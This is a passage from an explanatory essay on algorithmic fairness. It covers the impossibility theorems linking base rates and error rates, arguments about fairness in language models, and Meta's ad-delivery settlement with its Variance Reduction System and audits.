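| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Share of qualified people recommended | 80% | 80% |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people recommended | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |

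The tool achieves predictive parity, and qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being introduced to an employer. But the error rates are unequal, because an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to be introduced as an unqualified member of group B. The tool also fails demographic parity, by 30 percentage points.

The website could equalise the error rates by wrongly recommending 20% of the unqualified people in group B as well, which is 160 of 800. Only half of group B's 320 recommendations would then be right. Employers would soon notice that recommendations from group B were less reliable, and might start to discount them.

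Demographic parity leads to more errors. If the tool recommended 500 people from group B, at least 300 would be unqualified, because only 200 people in the group are qualified. If it instead cut group A to 200 recommendations, it would pass over at least 300 of that group's 500 qualified people.

### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering can't remove the conflict, because the quantities in the table are tied together by arithmetic:

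FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people whom the tool wrongly recommends.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommendations that are right.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the tool recommends.

The formula's derivation starts with the correct recommendations, which make up a share p × TPR of the whole group. For each correct recommendation there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong recommendations as a share of the group. Dividing that share by 1 − p, the unqualified share, gives the false positive rate.

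For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p). If the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, then PPV, TPR and FPR can't all be equal across the groups.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, the program had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races.

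Both findings were correct. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the same defendants and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With those base rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants if PPV and TPR are equal for both groups. The actual gap was wider because the program also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

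Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7, for example, turn out to be qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. The third is that unqualified people also have the same average score in both groups.

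To prove this with the numbers above, let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. For group A that means 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and for group B it means 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the tool must score every unqualified person 0 and every qualified person 1, which means it can never be wrong or unsure.

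The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by a human recruiter. Researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

### When the conflict disappears

One of the two exceptions is when the groups have equal base rates. If group B also had 500 qualified members, the same tool could make 400 right and 100 wrong recommendations in each group and satisfy all three measures. Tests with matched CVs avoid the problem because the two sets of applicants are equally qualified by design, so a model that ignores the names will satisfy all three measures.

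The other exception is perfect prediction. A tool that never erred would recommend 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, and would satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity. It would still violate demographic parity, which a perfectly accurate tool can satisfy only when the groups have equal base rates.

Base rates also depend on who decides what "qualified" means, just as the health program's ratings depended on measuring sickness by spending. If managers underrate the work of group B, some of the gap between 50% and 20% isn't real. The formula still holds for the recorded numbers, but equalising error rates measured against a faulty record won't make the tool fair to the people the record misjudges.

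### What a compromise costs

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sets a minimum on how unfair a useful tool must be. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in recommendation rates between the groups plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's power to tell people apart. That power is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

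In the version of the job-matching tool with equal error rates, TPR is 80% and FPR is 20% in both groups, so the tool's power is 60 points. It recommends 50% of group A and 32% of group B. This 18-point gap equals the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's power (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). No other tool with that much power in each group could have a smaller total. A website that wants less unfairness by this measure must accept a tool that is worse at finding qualified people, or serve groups that are more alike.

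The paper's title refers to a broader claim, that no finite set of measures is enough to certify a system as fair. Each measure compares the two groups in one respect, and if their data differ at all, they always differ in some further respect. But not every difference is unjust. It doesn't matter, for example, if one group's CVs are longer on average. How much the claim matters in practice also varies. In the COMPAS data, satisfying the two most informative measures left a difference too small to detect.

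### Settling for nearly equal

The theorems are most restrictive when fairness requires exact equality, which few employers would demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted gaps of up to 5 percentage points as equal. They found many possible tools that stayed within that limit on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together, as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points. They say differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

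A more accurate tool could meet the tolerance even in the worked example, where the base rates differ by 30 points. Suppose it recommended 415 people from group A, 375 of them qualified, and 187 from group B, 160 of them qualified. It would find 75% of the qualified people in group A and 80% in group B. Its recommendations would be right 90% of the time for group A and 86% for group B, and it would wrongly recommend 8% of the unqualified people in group A and 3.4% in group B. Every gap is within 5 points. An unqualified person in group A would still be more than twice as likely to be recommended as one in group B, because a tolerance set in percentage points allows large relative differences when the rates are low. The tool would also recommend 41.5% of group A and 18.7% of group B, since demographic parity isn't among the three measures.

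Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 27% and 9%. They did find some for New Yorkers' commuting times, although the base rates of racial groups there differed by as much as 21 points. This was probably because those rates were closer to a half, where solutions are more common. But the search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it shows only that a nearly fair selection exists. A real tool would have to find one without knowing the outcomes.

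*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a practical method that adjusts a finished model's predictions to keep violations of all three fairness measures, including demographic parity, small. In the researchers' experiments, the model lost little accuracy. Two of them worked at LinkedIn, a networking and recruitment site.

Other researchers relax different assumptions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition that is compatible with equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour is fixed. Applicants who expect a qualification to help them may get it, so a website's rule can change the base rates. The paper proves that a designer can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity,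 even when the groups face different costs. The proof shows that suitable rules exist, but a website would still need to know how its own users would respond.

This work makes the theorems less alarming for a single, well-defined tool. They rule out perfect fairness in every sense at once, but such a tool can often come close when the groups are similar and its predictions are good.

### Which measures fairness requires

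The theorems would matter less if some of the conflicting measures had little to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses an example with coins to argue that most of them are not requirements of fairness.

Each person receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. The algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions from the same information.

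If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, ten of the twenty people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people in room A who get tails and 40% of those in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 10% of the people in room A who get heads and 40% of those in room B. It predicts heads for twelve people in room A and is right about 75% of them, and for ten people in room B and is right about 60%. It therefore violates demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity, although it has treated no one unfairly because of their room. The results differ because room B contains more borderline cases. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, only calibration remains a possible requirement of fairness.

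The example shows that an unequal error rate does not by itself prove unfairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But Hedden acknowledges that race and sex, unlike the rooms in the example, affect which qualities people have the chance to acquire. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden also allows that violating a fairness criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can feed into an unfair decision. An employer that finds unequal error rates would therefore still have reason to investigate them.

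Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of the two error rates in each group, because predictive parity concerns how far an employer should believe a recommendation, whereas fairness usually concerns what people do. In the worked example, the tool wrongly recommends 20% of unqualified people in group A and wrongly passes over 20% of qualified ones, a ratio of 1. In group B the figures are 5% and 20%, a ratio of a quarter, so members of group A get the benefit of the doubt more readily.

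Hellman argues that such a gap suggests the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice, but that the gap isn't unfair by itself. Hellman would prefer to make the tool more accurate, even if that means letting it use race or sex to decide how much weight to give other information. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones.

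Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the debate defines the problem too narrowly. The measures conflict when people apply them to a single decision about two unequal groups and take everything before and after it as given. If COMPAS made perfect predictions, it would satisfy both sides of the original dispute, but a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants would still be jailed before trial, partly because past discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely.

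Green proposes changing what happens before and after the decision. In college admissions, governments could reduce the racial gap in schooling, so applicants' grades would differ less by race. They could also create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, so a rejection would do less harm. In hiring, the equivalents might be training for group B and a second route to an interview for people the tool does not select.

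Green accepts that the theorems hold for decisions about individuals in an unequal society. This advice still changes what follows from them, because policy partly determines base rates. But a recruiter who has to fill a post this month can't wait for better schools and must still choose which kind of unfairness to limit.

### Free text and knowledge of group membership

Everything so far concerns a tool with one task. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can make the general-purpose language models behind chatbots fair in general, even by a single nontrivial measure.

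They start from the theorems and say that real systems can't satisfy several measures of fairness at once, "even to an approximation". The results of Bell and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues contradict this claim for many datasets, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

One traditional standard, fairness through unawareness, requires that a system never receive the protected attribute. When couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. A bank can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but a language model learns from free text, which is full of clues to age, sex and origin. Models can guess these traits from a person's Reddit posts.

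Removing the clues would also damage the text. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story about a woman called Alice who grew up in Portugal and therefore found a trip to South America easy. If an editor replaced "Portugal" with "a country", readers would lose the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. In languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish and German, removing every trace of gender could require new vocabulary.

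This part of the argument succeeds, but it rules out only a weak standard of fairness, because a model can still use proxies for a hidden attribute, and hiding it doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. An applicant cares whether her sex affects the model's decision. Matched CVs can test for that effect, and concept erasure can reduce it, without removing all information about sex from the model.

Anthis and colleagues point out that a search engine's fairness to website owners has traditionally been judged by how many visitors each site receives. That measure means little if a chatbot explains how to roast coffee without sending anyone to the sites it learned from. This is a real question of fairness on the internet, but it concerns payment and credit more than protected attributes.

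### No fixed population or use

Demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity all need a defined population, and the last two also need a correct answer for each person. A county court can supply both, but a chatbot's developer can't, because people all over the world use the same model for tasks that include ranking CVs, diagnosing rashes and writing wedding speeches. Some of these tasks, such as writing a speech, have no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate.

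Even when the task stays the same, a tool that meets a fairness criterion in one population can fail it in another. One version of the job-matching tool, for example, recommends 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. In a city where half of each group is qualified, its recommendations are right 80% of the time for both groups, so it achieves predictive parity. In a city with the base rates of the worked example, the same tool's recommendations are right 80% of the time for group A but 50% for group B, which violates predictive parity. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on.

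Two other ideas of fairness avoid comparing group averages, but they need information of their own. *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two people u and v,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

where p is a person's chance of a favourable outcome and D is a number from 0 to 1 that says how different the two people are for the task in question. If two applicants differ by only 0.05, their chances of a recommendation may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The difficulty is choosing D. Two people who are nearly identical as candidates for a sales job may be very different as candidates for a kidney transplant, and a general-purpose model would need a suitable D for every task.

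*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same result if their protected attribute had been different. This is more demanding than a counterfactual test, which might change only the name on a CV. If Emily had been born a boy, her school subjects, her first job and the gap in her career might all have been different. Applying the standard means working out which of these would have changed and why, and that is far harder for every use of a chatbot than for one hiring decision, where it is already hard.

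Some researchers have tried to guarantee fairness without knowing the task. *Fair Representation* (2021) proposes recoding people's data so that any system later built on it will be approximately fair by several measures, but this makes the data less useful for telling people apart. Matsui Smola and Smola show that some such loss is unavoidable when base rates differ, because data that are perfectly fair, both overall and among people with the same outcome, retain no information about who is qualified.

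This objection is the hardest to answer. It means that a developer can't test a model once and promise that it will be fair everywhere. But it doesn't show that a model must discriminate in some use, because a model can fail one of these measures without wronging anyone, as in the coin example.

### Attributes that multiply

The attributes that a model should ignore also depend on its use. Sex, for example, should not affect hiring decisions but can matter in medicine. Anthis and colleagues add that removing every attribute that is ever sensitive would leave a model with little information to use. The alternative is to change how the model treats an attribute only during tasks where it is sensitive, which they considered infeasible with the methods they knew.

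Combining attributes also multiplies the number of groups to compare. The ages, genders and racial groups that Tamkin and colleagues tested make 135 combinations. Adding six religions and whether a person has a disability would make 1,620. Bell and colleagues show that the largest difference in base rates between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, is at least as great as the largest difference between the broad groups, and usually greater. Larger differences make it harder to meet several measures of fairness at once.

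The large number of group combinations is a greater obstacle to proving equal accuracy than to finding unequal treatment. Measuring error rates requires real people with known outcomes, and an employer may have only two or three applicants in a given combination, or none. A counterfactual test requires only text, so Tamkin and colleagues could cover all 135 combinations. Concept erasure later succeeded with race and gender in hiring, which suggests that Anthis and colleagues were too pessimistic about changing a model during one task only, when the attributes are named and the use is known.

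### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Online decisions often pass through several systems, and the result can be unfair even if each system is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) illustrates this with a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser who compete for one space on a web page.

Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for the job. The job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The household advertiser has evidence that the woman is more likely to buy, so it bids for her 60% of the time and for him 20% of the time, and it always outbids the job advertiser. The job advert therefore appears only when the household advertiser does not bid. The woman sees it with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and the man with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. He is twice as likely to see it, although each advertiser treats people alike if they are equally suitable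 for its purpose.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks where people differ in relevant ways, there are pairs of systems that are individually fair on their own but unfair when they compete, whatever rule settles who wins. They do not show that every pair behaves this way. Parts that look unfair can also combine into a fair whole.

They also propose a remedy in which the website first picks one of the two advertisers at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and considers only that advertiser's bid. With even odds, the woman and the man would each see the job advert 25% of the time. The website would earn less, because it would often pass over the higher bidder and would leave some spaces empty.

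The order of decisions can also cause unfairness. If a company assesses each applicant fairly but stops once it has filled the post, it favours people who applied early, and people with friends at the company tend to hear about jobs first.

Anthis and colleagues apply this to language models, which developers increasingly connect to one another. A recruiter might use one AI agent to find candidates, another to rank them and a third to write the invitations. If the first agent overlooks women, even a fair ranking won't add them. Certifying each agent as fair therefore gives little assurance about the whole chain, but the recruiter can still test it by comparing the people who could have applied with those who were invited.

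Anthis and colleagues think connecting models could also help. A second model might check the first model's output and enforce whatever fairness requires in a given setting. They warn that the second model could just as easily repeat the first one's blind spots.

### Fairness in one use at a time

The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that any mathematical result would depend on the assumptions chosen, and that new definitions designed for general-purpose models might avoid the difficulties. They also leave open how far a real system could satisfy the existing measures. "Impossible" here mostly means that nobody has a workable way to define, check and enforce fairness across an unlimited range of uses. Unlike the formula that links error rates to base rates, this is a judgment about feasibility that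 better methods could overturn.

They do consider fairness in a particular setting a workable goal. They recommend that researchers test models on real uses and the harms that could follow, and involve the people affected. They also recommend that developers share information about how people use their products. AI systems could help write and run the tests, because no team of people could cover so many settings by hand.

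For the recruiter's firm, that means deciding which applicants to compare, what counts as success in a sales manager and which gaps to tolerate. The measure it chooses also affects what it needs to know. It can check predictive parity among the people it hires by seeing how they perform. To learn how many good applicants the chatbot passed over, it would need evidence about people it turned away, which it could get, for instance, by hiring a few of them anyway.

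## The view that the problem lies in platforms and society

Some critics think that most of the problem comes from how online platforms work and from the inequality behind them, so correcting a model leaves the cause in place. For example, a firm can test its chatbot on everyone who applied for a job, but the test does not cover people who never saw the job advertised. Who sees the advertisement depends on the platform, on what other advertisers will pay, and on what similar people have clicked before.

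### The case against "solving" bias

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, object to fixing AI systems one at a time. They say researchers and businesses have become absorbed in competing mathematical definitions of fairness, which has also narrowed the thinking of lawyers, ethicists and journalists. In their view, bias is a social problem, and treating it as a computing problem obscures its causes.

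Apparent success in removing bias can also do harm. Powles and Nissenbaum give the example of a facial recognition system that works poorly on women of colour. Its developer could close the gap by collecting more photographs of them, but that would produce a better tool for watching people, and the women it now recognises might well prefer the less accurate version. Powles and Nissenbaum would rather ask whether anyone should build such systems at all, and who gets to decide. They also want the public to be able to stop the ones that do society too much harm.

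In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) argues that society continually reproduces inequality rather than simply inheriting it from the past. If so, a developer who corrects this year's training data will find much the same skew in next year's.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the argument in terms of abstraction, the habit programmers learn of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as employment or criminal justice, and that it is a mistake to attribute it to a tool inside one. Their main example is a program that scores defendants' risk. Its makers might guarantee that the racial gap in its recommendations stays below some limit. But judges follow the recommendations only some of the time,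 and if they overrule them more often for one group, the racial gap in who goes to jail may still exceed that limit.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose the recruiter's chatbot shortlists ten men and ten equally qualified women, and the sales director then crosses off four of the women because they have young children. The chatbot's rankings would pass a test for bias, but the firm would still have discriminated.

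A new tool can also change how people make decisions. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and a score that measures only dangerousness may lead them to think less about rehabilitation.

This argument shows that testing a model alone isn't enough to call the hiring process fair. It doesn't show that changing the model is pointless, and Selbst and colleagues, who work on fair machine learning themselves, don't say it is. They advise designers to include at least one social element, as well as the technical one, in what they treat as the system. Online advertising is a good test of this advice because the platform, the advertisers and the users together produce the skew there, and researchers have measured it.

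### How an auction can hide a job advert from women

Whenever a Facebook user scrolls to a space for an advert, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook ranks the adverts by what it calls total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The advertiser usually just sets a budget, and the platform places the bids.

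Suppose the recruiter's firm advertises its sales job to both men and women and bids $1 per click. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the advert is worth $1 × 0.02 = $0.02 for a man and $0.01 for a woman. If a rival advert is worth $0.015 for every user, the job advert is shown only to men, even though the platform predicted that women would click half as often as men. Real auctions are less extreme, because rivals vary and the platform makes a separate prediction for each person.

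Nobody in this example set out to exclude women. The predictions may even be perfectly accurate, leaving an engineer no errors to fix in the prediction model. Women might click less because they have learned that such firms rarely hire them, and a woman who would have clicked anyway then misses the job because other women click less. Even if women and men clicked equally often, the ad could still reach fewer women if another advertiser paid more to reach them, as in Dwork and Ilvento's example of the household goods advertiser.

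### Lumber jobs and cashier jobs on Facebook

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that this happens on a real platform. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts, targeted the adverts in each comparison identically, and recorded who saw them. Facebook reported the sex of the audience but not its race, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race is on the public record. They chose only white voters from some areas and only Black voters from others, and could then work out viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported.

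When the team ran the same advert several times, changing only the daily budget from $1 to $50, men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so campaigns with small budgets lose the auctions to show them adverts.

The advert's content mattered much more. The audience for lumber job adverts was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75% Black. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

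To find out whether users' reactions caused the skew, Ali and colleagues made pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically male and female pictures differently. Viewers couldn't have caused that difference, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested in them.

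The findings are seven years old and come from one platform. They also concern the researchers' own adverts, so they can't show how skewed job adverts were in general. But they establish that an advertiser who targets everyone may reach mostly one group without knowing it.

### Clicks that shape later rankings

Platforms record who clicks on what and use the record to steer later adverts. This can preserve errors that exclude people. Suppose women and men are equally likely to click on the sales advert, at 2%, and the platform tests it on 100 women. There is about a 40% chance that at most one of them will click. If that happens, the platform estimates a rate of 1% or less, the advert starts losing its auctions for women, and the platform collects no further clicks that could correct the estimate. If chance had instead made the estimate too high, the platform would have kept showing the advert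 and soon discovered the error.

A platform can guard against this by showing some adverts at random and learning from the results. But this does not address a second, slower feedback loop in society. Women who never see adverts for sales jobs don't apply for them, firms keep hiring men, and in the next round of data women appear to have little interest in sales.

### One model screening for many employers

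People who do see a job advert may be screened by the same software at every firm they apply to. One applicant alleges this in a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies such software. When many decision-makers rely on one system, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. If the same people are turned down everywhere as a result, they call that *outcome homogenisation*.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and so is any fairness measure applied to one employer at a time. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so the real difference is smaller, but an applicant whom one manager dislikes can usually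 try another.

Monoculture can hurt employers as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when firms all adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm used before. When firms judge applicants separately, the second firm has a chance to spot someone the first one missed.

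How far this happens in practice depends on what the firms share. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested this on standard fairness datasets in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. The results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended on how each was adapted. Karvonen and Marks's later findings in hiring are consistent with this, since changing the prompt made one model's racial gap appear or vanish. Two employers who use the same chatbot with different instructions may therefore reject different people, but a hiring platform that sells both the same finished product removes that variation.

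### The settlement with Meta

The US government has tried to correct one of these mechanisms, the skewed delivery of adverts. The federal housing department opened a complaint against Facebook in 2018 and charged it with discrimination in 2019. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, and settled with it at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged both disparate treatment, on the grounds that Meta's algorithms relied on characteristics such as race and sex, and disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

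The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) ordered Meta to build what became the Variance Reduction System, or VRS, for housing adverts. The system starts from the eligible audience, meaning all the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. It weights each user by the number of adverts they saw in the past 30 days and works out what share of those views belongs to each group. Then it compares these shares with the shares of views that the housing advert actually gives to each group:

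variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men receive 40% of the advert's views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This means that 10% of the advert's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible split.

While the advert runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and reduces it by applying a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bid. In the sales example, a multiplier of 1.6 for women would raise the advert's value from $0.01 to $0.016, just enough to beat the rival. The part of the system that chooses the multiplier uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest overall measurement, but isn't given the individual user's race or sex. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames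 and postcodes.

### What the compliance reports found

The settlement required only a set share of adverts to meet limits of 10% and 5%, and raised that share in steps during 2023. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, with the government's consent, and paid for its work. The table gives the results for housing adverts with more than 1,000 views, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) described as the vast majority. The later results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

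| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, first period | Target from end of 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target and improved on every measure. Even so, nearly a third of these adverts exceeded the 5% limit for race in mid-2024. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. Using invented data, it also found that the results were sensitive to how confident the system had to be before it assigned someone a race. The reports are therefore good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly, but weaker evidence of what users saw.

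### What an outside audit found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran two copies of the same advert for 24 hours, on a $20 budget each, and labelled one as a housing advert to switch the VRS on. Real housing adverts must carry the label, so they used non-housing adverts, including ones for golf, a hair product aimed at Black women, and two universities. They tested six adverts on three separate audiences, once for race and once for sex, which gave 36 pairs.

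The VRS clearly reduced variance by race. It brought all 18 adverts from above 10% to below 10%, and 15 of them to below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 were already below 5% without it. These figures slightly overstate how well the system works. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that ran with the VRS on, and those adverts were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. But adverts for things as different as golf and hair products are unlikely to have drawn such similar audiences by chance.

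With the VRS on, each advert reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advert less. This is *levelling down*, in which a system narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off and helps nobody. It could also happen in the sales example if the platform multiplied the bid for men by 0.7 instead of raising the bid for women. The advert would then be worth $0.014 for a man and would always lose to the rival, so the gap would close because neither men nor women saw the advert.

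Imana and colleagues also point out gaps in what the settlement counts:

- It counts views and ignores how many different people saw the advert. If the eligible shares are equal, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.
- An advert with 1,000 views counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts from 2024, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving most of what people see uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it does.

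An alternative that splits an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. The losses therefore came from Meta's design and are not necessary for fairness.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, draws on this audit to set minimum standards for platforms. The system should count people instead of views, cover large campaigns, avoid levelling down, and give outsiders enough data to check it. It should also cover insurance, education and health care, and every protected attribute. The VRS deals only with race and sex, and treats them separately, so an advert could satisfy it while missing Black women. Ebadolahi, who wrote for the advocacy group Upturn, also wants the goal to be independent of past ad delivery, whereas Meta's baseline gives less weight to groups that saw fewer adverts in the past month.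 These criticisms are persuasive, but they aren't independent evidence, because Aleksandra Korolova co-wrote both the 2019 study and the audit, and gave Ebadolahi feedback.

### After the settlement's term

The agreement's orders bound Meta only until June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Meta may have kept the VRS running after June 2026, but the agreement no longer requires it to do so or to show anyone the results.

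Meta's limits on targeting have lasted longer. In January 2025 it extended the restrictions on housing and job adverts to a wider class of financial products. ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*, a record of companies' terms, still listed such limits in Meta's advertising policy in August 2026. They restrict which users an advertiser may choose, but the lumber adverts showed that delivery can be badly skewed even when the advertiser chooses everyone.

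### Changing a platform without changing society

People who want to correct AI systems can reply that a platform is much easier to change than a society. Nobody can quickly undo the history that makes men and women click on different jobs, but Meta was able to measure the resulting skew and reduce it within months of switching on the VRS. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica in 2022 that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility. People looking for a flat this month can't wait for deeper reforms, and a platform that shows them the advert helps them whether or not it addresses the cause of the skew.

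The critics' own proposals support this reply more than their rhetoric does. Counting people instead of views and splitting budgets between groups are both technical repairs, though they also account for the market around the model. Powles and Nissenbaum ask whether a system should be built at all. That question has more force for facial recognition than for housing adverts, because a person can avoid harm by going unrecognised but gains nothing from never hearing about a flat.

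Meta's record also supports much of the structural critique. The VRS adjusted bids but did not change the differences in behaviour and demand that skew the auctions. After Meta introduced it, adverts that Imana and colleagues ran without it were still heavily skewed by race, so the correction lasts only as long as Meta applies it. Meta also left advertisers to pay the extra cost, and built the system only under pressure from a federal investigation and a lawsuit.

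Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit adverts, but without binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran their hair product advert three times under each label. With no label, 60% to 65% of its views went to Black users. That share fell to about 43% or 44% when the advert was labelled as housing, close to Black users' estimated 42% share of the eligible audience, but only to between 55% and 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. The test used only one advert, which was not a real job advert, but the platform and the picture were the same each time. Meta evidently could correct the skew under all three labels, but it did so fully only for housing, where a court could check the results.

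## The view that correcting bias introduces another bias

Meta narrowed the racial gap in its housing adverts by adjusting advertisers' bids. Some people regard any such adjustment as a bias itself, because somebody has decided what the mix of groups should be and pushed the system's output towards it. The Trump administration and the AI company xAI have made this argument about AI models, in official documents and in court.

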